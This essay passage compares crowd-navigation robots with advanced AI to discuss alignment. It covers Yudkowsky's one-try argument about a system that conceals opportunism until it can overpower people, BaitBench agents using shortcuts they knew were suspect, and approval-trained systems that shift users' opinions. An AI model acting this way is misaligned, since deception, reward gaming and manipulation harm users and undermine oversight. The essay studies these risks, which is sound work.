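Delivery robots on pavements are a milder case. Josh Robertson, who started the Chicago petition, told CBS News that his family instinctively got out of a robot's way. One sidestep is a trivial inconvenience, but MyJoyOnline cites a forecast of 2.1 million delivery robots worldwide by 2034, and if each had 100 encounters a day, the daily total would be 210 million. People could give pavements over to machines this way without ever making a single decision to do so. But robots on a pavement are easy to see, and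 cities have responded. Toronto has banned them since 2021, and San Francisco restricts them. Christiano's scenario is harder to escape because people would not understand what was going wrong.

He proposed the low-stakes setting to divide alignment into more manageable problems. If no small set of decisions matters much, the main difficulty is finding a good objective, which is a separate problem from preventing catastrophes. Some optimists think that current training methods have largely solved the low-stakes part. That view is hard to reconcile with BaitBench, where AI agents often recognised a shortcut as suspect and used it anyway. Still, the division shows that crowd robots are good for studying objectives but give researchers very little practice at preventing catastrophes.

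### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the outcome of AI development depends on avoiding catastrophes. They argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to overpower them. Whatever they learn must then work on AI that is strong enough to do so, because if it fails, nobody will be left to try again.

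Yudkowsky makes this argument at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks the stronger system would differ from the weaker ones in more than ability. A weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't win against people, while a strong one may conclude that it can. Similarly, someone who handles ten dollars honestly may not be safe with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

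Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new clerk is an opportunist, who will steal as soon as the prize is worth the risk. Neither an honest clerk nor a careful opportunist would steal ten dollars, so after a thousand ten-dollar trials with no theft, the chance that the clerk is an opportunist is still 10%, and more trials of the same kind won't change it.

Yudkowsky also discusses two lost spacecraft. One of them, the Viking 1 lander, worked on Mars for six years, and its designers had made it possible to update its software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to look after its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including any that would fix the mistake. In Christiano's formula, a mistake that prevents its own correction corresponds to an infinite k.

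Engineers lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up during the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics very well and had experience with earlier probes, but no test on Earth would have exactly reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

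One possible objection is that people will make many attempts to control AI, not just one. Yudkowsky answers that the French army fought many battles in 1940, but France had only one chance to avoid defeat. Several AI systems might keep each other in check, but he counts that plan as part of the one chance too. If it failed badly enough, people could not replace it with a better one.

### What can people learn beforehand?

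A commenter on *Irretrievability* named Christiano, Sam Marks, Joe Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris as people Yudkowsky seems to be answering. According to another commenter, they accept that there is a first critical try but think people can learn a great deal from experiments before it. In their view, if a certain kind of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in systems still too weak to do much damage. If it appears only late, the earlier systems may be trustworthy enough to do much of the safety research.

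Yudkowsky agrees that early experiments teach people something, and he complains that critics keep saying he denies it. He accepts that earlier probes helped NASA and that the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them. But he claims that partial knowledge usually produces something that almost works, which isn't good enough when the failure can't be corrected.

How much we can learn from the experiments depends on how often a dangerous system would reveal itself. In the example of the clerk, suppose opportunists slip and steal the ten dollars in one trial out of 100. After 300 honest trials, the chance that the clerk is an opportunist falls from 10% to about 0.5%. If opportunists slip only once in 10,000 trials, the same 300 trials lower it to just 9.7%. A more capable system would presumably slip less often, so a rate measured on weak systems may be much too high for strong ones.

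Yudkowsky's examples don't settle how much carries over. He chose famous failures, and even Viking 1 landed and worked for six years before someone broke it. He answers that competent engineers attempt only projects that well-understood science already suggests should work, and he argues that AI developers understand their systems more as alchemists understood chemicals than as NASA understood physics. If so, Viking is a poor reason for optimism about AI. But the comparison with alchemy is itself an analogy, and it doesn't show how far a particular safety method would carry over to a stronger system. The second commenter makes much the same objection, saying that the disagreement is about how much transfers and that the post has no argument that could determine this.

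The two sides agree that some failures would be final and that earlier systems can teach people something. They disagree about whether dangerous tendencies will show up while systems are still weak, whether methods that work on weak systems will fail rarely enough on stronger ones, and how much of the research people can hand over to AI. In *TASTE*, most models were no better than chance at judging safety proposals, which suggests that letting AI choose which research to pursue would be premature. Doing so would also make it harder to tell when the critical try takes place, because people might lose their last chance to correct a mistake when they come to depend on AI systems for safety research, well before any system could overpower them.

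Researchers could test part of this disagreement by developing a safety method on one generation of models, applying it unchanged to the next, and recording how much worse it does. If the method kept working over several generations, Yudkowsky's critics would have more reason for optimism. He could still reply that those models were all too weak to win, and that the first model strong enough to win would face a choice they never had.

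## When the machine changes the people it learns from

Anyone who corrects a machine needs some idea of what it should have done instead. In a corridor, the easiest guide is what pedestrians do, and Johnson and Kuipers used them as the model when they taught the wheelchair Vulcan to keep right. This works only if people want a machine to behave as they do, and if they behave much the same way once the machine is among them.

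### Manners for people and manners for machines

When two people meet head-on, each usually gives way a little. In the test that Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, a robot should instead move aside early in a head-on meeting, stop for a person who crosses its path, and yield at a blind corner if it hasn't avoided the meeting altogether. It may go first only if it reaches a narrow doorway before the person does, or if the person waves it through. Ideally, the person would hardly notice the robot.

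Suppose pedestrians who meet head-on each give way half the time. A robot that copied them perfectly would fail this standard in half its meetings, and training it on more recordings of pedestrians would only increase its confidence in the wrong behavior.

Imitation can still work if someone demonstrates the robot's part. Pirk and colleagues recorded 300 expert examples of the head-on meeting and trained a network on them. Over 20 runs each, the trained network received an average rating of 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for an ordinary planner. But the instructions told participants that the robot was supposed to yield, so the ratings partly measure how well it met the designers' expectations.

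People judge robots and humans differently, but they aren't always stricter with robots. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, found that people were more lenient when a robot broke a social norm than when a person did. But people can forgive behavior they don't want, so a robot that learned only from complaints would learn that it is allowed to come closer to people than another person is.

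This leniency may not last. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) studied how people react to robots during an evacuation. People felt calmer when a robot pulled into a niche to let them pass. They rated a robot worse for delay when its strategy ignored an available niche, though the effect was small. The proposed explanation is that people come to expect more of a robot that moves skilfully.

The same movement can also mean something different when a robot makes it. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that stopped in front of passengers in an airport hall. They couldn't tell whether it was letting them go first, so they walked around it on both sides. The robot had not been yielding, and it soon started up again.

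People also act differently towards robots. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) found that walkers tended to let a robot go first even when they were likely to pass ahead of it, which they did not do with another person. A robot that learned from its own encounters would therefore learn the opposite of what Pirk and colleagues want.

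Arguments can have a similar effect. Experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* found that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI. They may still not want AI to canvass them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures changes in attitude but not whether people consider the practice legitimate. A campaign that learned only from changes in attitude would use AI more and more, whatever people thought of it.

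### The freezing robot

A robot that follows social norms perfectly still has to predict where people will go, which depends partly on what the robot does. In 2010, Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described what happens when a planner doesn't account for this, which they called the freezing robot problem.

The planner first predicts each person's path. These predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, so in a busy room the areas people might occupy quickly grow to cover the whole floor. Every route then looks unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a wild detour. Better prediction solves this problem in a sparse crowd.

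In a dense crowd, even perfect prediction isn't enough, as Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. The planner looks for the robot path r with the lowest expected cost,

J(r) = ∫ c(r, f) p(f | z) df,

where f stands for everyone else's paths, z for what the sensors have recorded so far, and c for the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The prediction p(f | z) doesn't contain r, so the planner assumes that people will walk exactly the same way whatever the robot does. If it knows their paths perfectly, it has to fit its own path into the space they leave. As more people enter the room, that space runs out.

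Suppose three people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. The people and the robot are each half a metre wide. If the people are evenly spaced, there are four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, and the robot fits through none of them. But if the two people beside one of the middle gaps each move about 16 centimetres away from it, as people often do for each other, the gap widens to 70 centimetres and the robot can pass with 10 centimetres to spare on each side.

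A robot could account for its effect on people by predicting how they will respond to each path it might take, on the assumption that they will give way. Trautman rejects this because it treats the robot as if it could control the crowd. He says it would make the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous, much like the simulated policies that hit somebody about half the time once people stopped stepping aside.

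His alternative treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, write this joint model as

p(r, f | z) ∝ ψ(r, f) p(r | z) p(f | z).

The last two factors measure how likely the robot and the people would be to take these paths if they ignored each other. The factor ψ is close to zero if the paths bring the robot and a person too close together at the same moment, and close to one otherwise. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, and the robot follows its part.

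In the corridor, ψ rules out the combination in which the robot drives through and nobody moves. Suppose people's sideways positions vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Before ψ is applied, two people moving 16 centimetres each is about 52% as probable as nobody moving, and one person moving the full 32.5 centimetres is 27% as probable. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to solutions in which people share the effort, though nobody programmed a rule about fairness. If somebody keeps coming straight on, the new observations outweigh the expectation that they will move aside, and the robot goes around them.

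Trautman tested these ideas in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the joint model. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, every planner failed consistently, including the joint model, which relies on people being able to make room.

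Testing such a planner is also difficult because people react to the robot. Trautman and Patel report that one version had no collisions among simulated people but was unsafe in 17% of runs among recorded pedestrians. They attribute the difference to simulated people giving way too readily. Recorded pedestrians are unrealistic in the opposite way, because they were recorded without the robot and can't make room for it.

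### How a robot's conduct gets into its data

A robot that changes how people walk also changes what it can learn from them. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz, 2024) fitted a model of walking to pedestrians more than 3 metres from a robot. The model's average error in predicting people near the robot was 0.75 metres when it treated the robot as another pedestrian, and 0.59 metres when it had a separate term for the robot. Some of that improvement may come from fitting two more numbers to the data, but it is consistent with Vassallo and colleagues' finding that people treat robots differently.

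This could feed back into training. Suppose engineers retrain a robot every month so that it presses on as often as people have been giving way to it. At first it presses on in 50% of encounters, and people give way in 60%. When the robot's rate of pressing on rises by one percentage point, the rate at which people give way rises by s points.

If s is 0.5, the robot presses on in 60% of encounters after the first retraining and 65% after the second, and it settles at 70%. If s is 0.8, it ends up never giving way. In general, an initial lean of d percentage points away from an even split grows to d/(1 − s), up to a maximum of 50.

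Checking the robot's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem, because by the end it predicts exactly how often people give way. Those predictions don't measure whether people like giving way, which nobody has asked them.

Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Johnson and Kuipers retrained a robot on people it had already influenced, so their experiments show only one step of this loop. Pedestrians near Vulcan moved slightly to the right, so a second round of counting would presumably have strengthened the norm the robot had already learned. That would have done little harm with a convention like this.

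Engineers can also train a robot to influence people less. Agrawal and colleagues simulated each pedestrian's next step with and without the robot's effect, and penalised the robot for the difference. On a simulated pavement, pedestrians strayed 0.69 metres from their undisturbed paths, compared with 0.78 for a similar robot trained without the penalty. The penalised robot did significantly better than its three rivals in only two of five settings, and it did worse than two of those rivals when people closed in on it from all sides. The method also needs a good model of what people would have done without the robot.

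### How far AI moves opinions

Researchers can use a control group to estimate what opinions people would have held without the machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that participants used for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each member's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

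The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of attitudes, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the covert group still never saw it mentioned. Low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because even among people the chatbot reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it was growing.

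Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they didn't detectably use it less during the experiment.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured it immediately afterwards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. In the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points at first to 1.9 after five to ten months. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

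The human persuaders in these experiments included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

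AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

People could hardly tell which claims were false, and this finding matters most for a machine that learns from feedback. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether listeners thought it had made things up, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot. A developer who trained a system on such ratings would reward it for making more claims, with little reward for making them true.

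### Does the loop carry over?

The calculation for the pushy robot gives a rough idea of what these results would mean if developers kept retraining a system to argue for each side in proportion to the share of its users who favoured that side. Going from equal time for both sides to always arguing for one raises that side's share of the time from 50% to 100%, a change of 50 points, so s is the shift in opinion divided by 50. The middle row assumes that the 21-point shift would fade as the shifts in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did.

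| Influence on opinion | Points moved | s | A 10-point lean grows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert argument for eight weeks | 1 | 0.02 | 10.2 points |
| Open conversation, months later | About 3 | 0.06 | 10.6 points |
| Open conversation, straight afterwards | 21 | 0.42 | 17.2 points |

On these figures, the loop is weak unless people often have openly persuasive conversations. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figures come from one policy and a deliberately restrained chatbot not trained to persuade. People might also be easier to influence on questions they bring to an assistant themselves, such as whether to change jobs.

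The result also depends on how developers use the data. As with the answers about assisted dying, a system trained to maximise approval always sides with the majority. A very small influence on people's opinions can preserve a majority that would otherwise have disappeared. If support for the majority's answer would have slipped to 49.5%, but the system's influence adds one percentage point, support stays at 50.5% and the system keeps giving the same answer.

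People respond to both crowd robots and advanced AI, and a planner that ignores this will make bad choices. But Trautman's warning about machines that predict these responses applies differently to each. A robot that expects everyone to give way is dangerous because it is often wrong, and a collision or near miss will expose the error. With an advanced AI system, the danger comes from accurately predicting how each person will respond to each argument. If the system is trained to maximise approval, changing what people approve of becomes one of its options, and more accurate predictions make that option more useful.

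A machine treated as just another participant can still change the people it learns from. The joint model works in a dining hall partly because the robot looks for the most probable set of paths instead of the best result for itself, and partly because it can move people only a few centimetres. A system that chooses whatever earns the most reward has neither restraint.

Developers also cannot simply penalise influence, as Agrawal and colleagues did. A robot that leaves every pedestrian's path unchanged is close to ideal, but a tutor is useful only if they sometimes change what a student thinks. Developers would have to separate influence people would welcome from influence they would object to, and the feedback used to do this may come from people the system has already persuaded.

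Designers could ask people what they want before the conversation and hold the system to those answers, but the system would then have to ignore anything people learned from it. Waiting some months before counting a change of mind would filter out most passing effects. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would leave 1.9 points of a 12.9-point effect. The remaining change could reflect something true that people learned or something false that they still believe, and we couldn't tell which from their answers alone.
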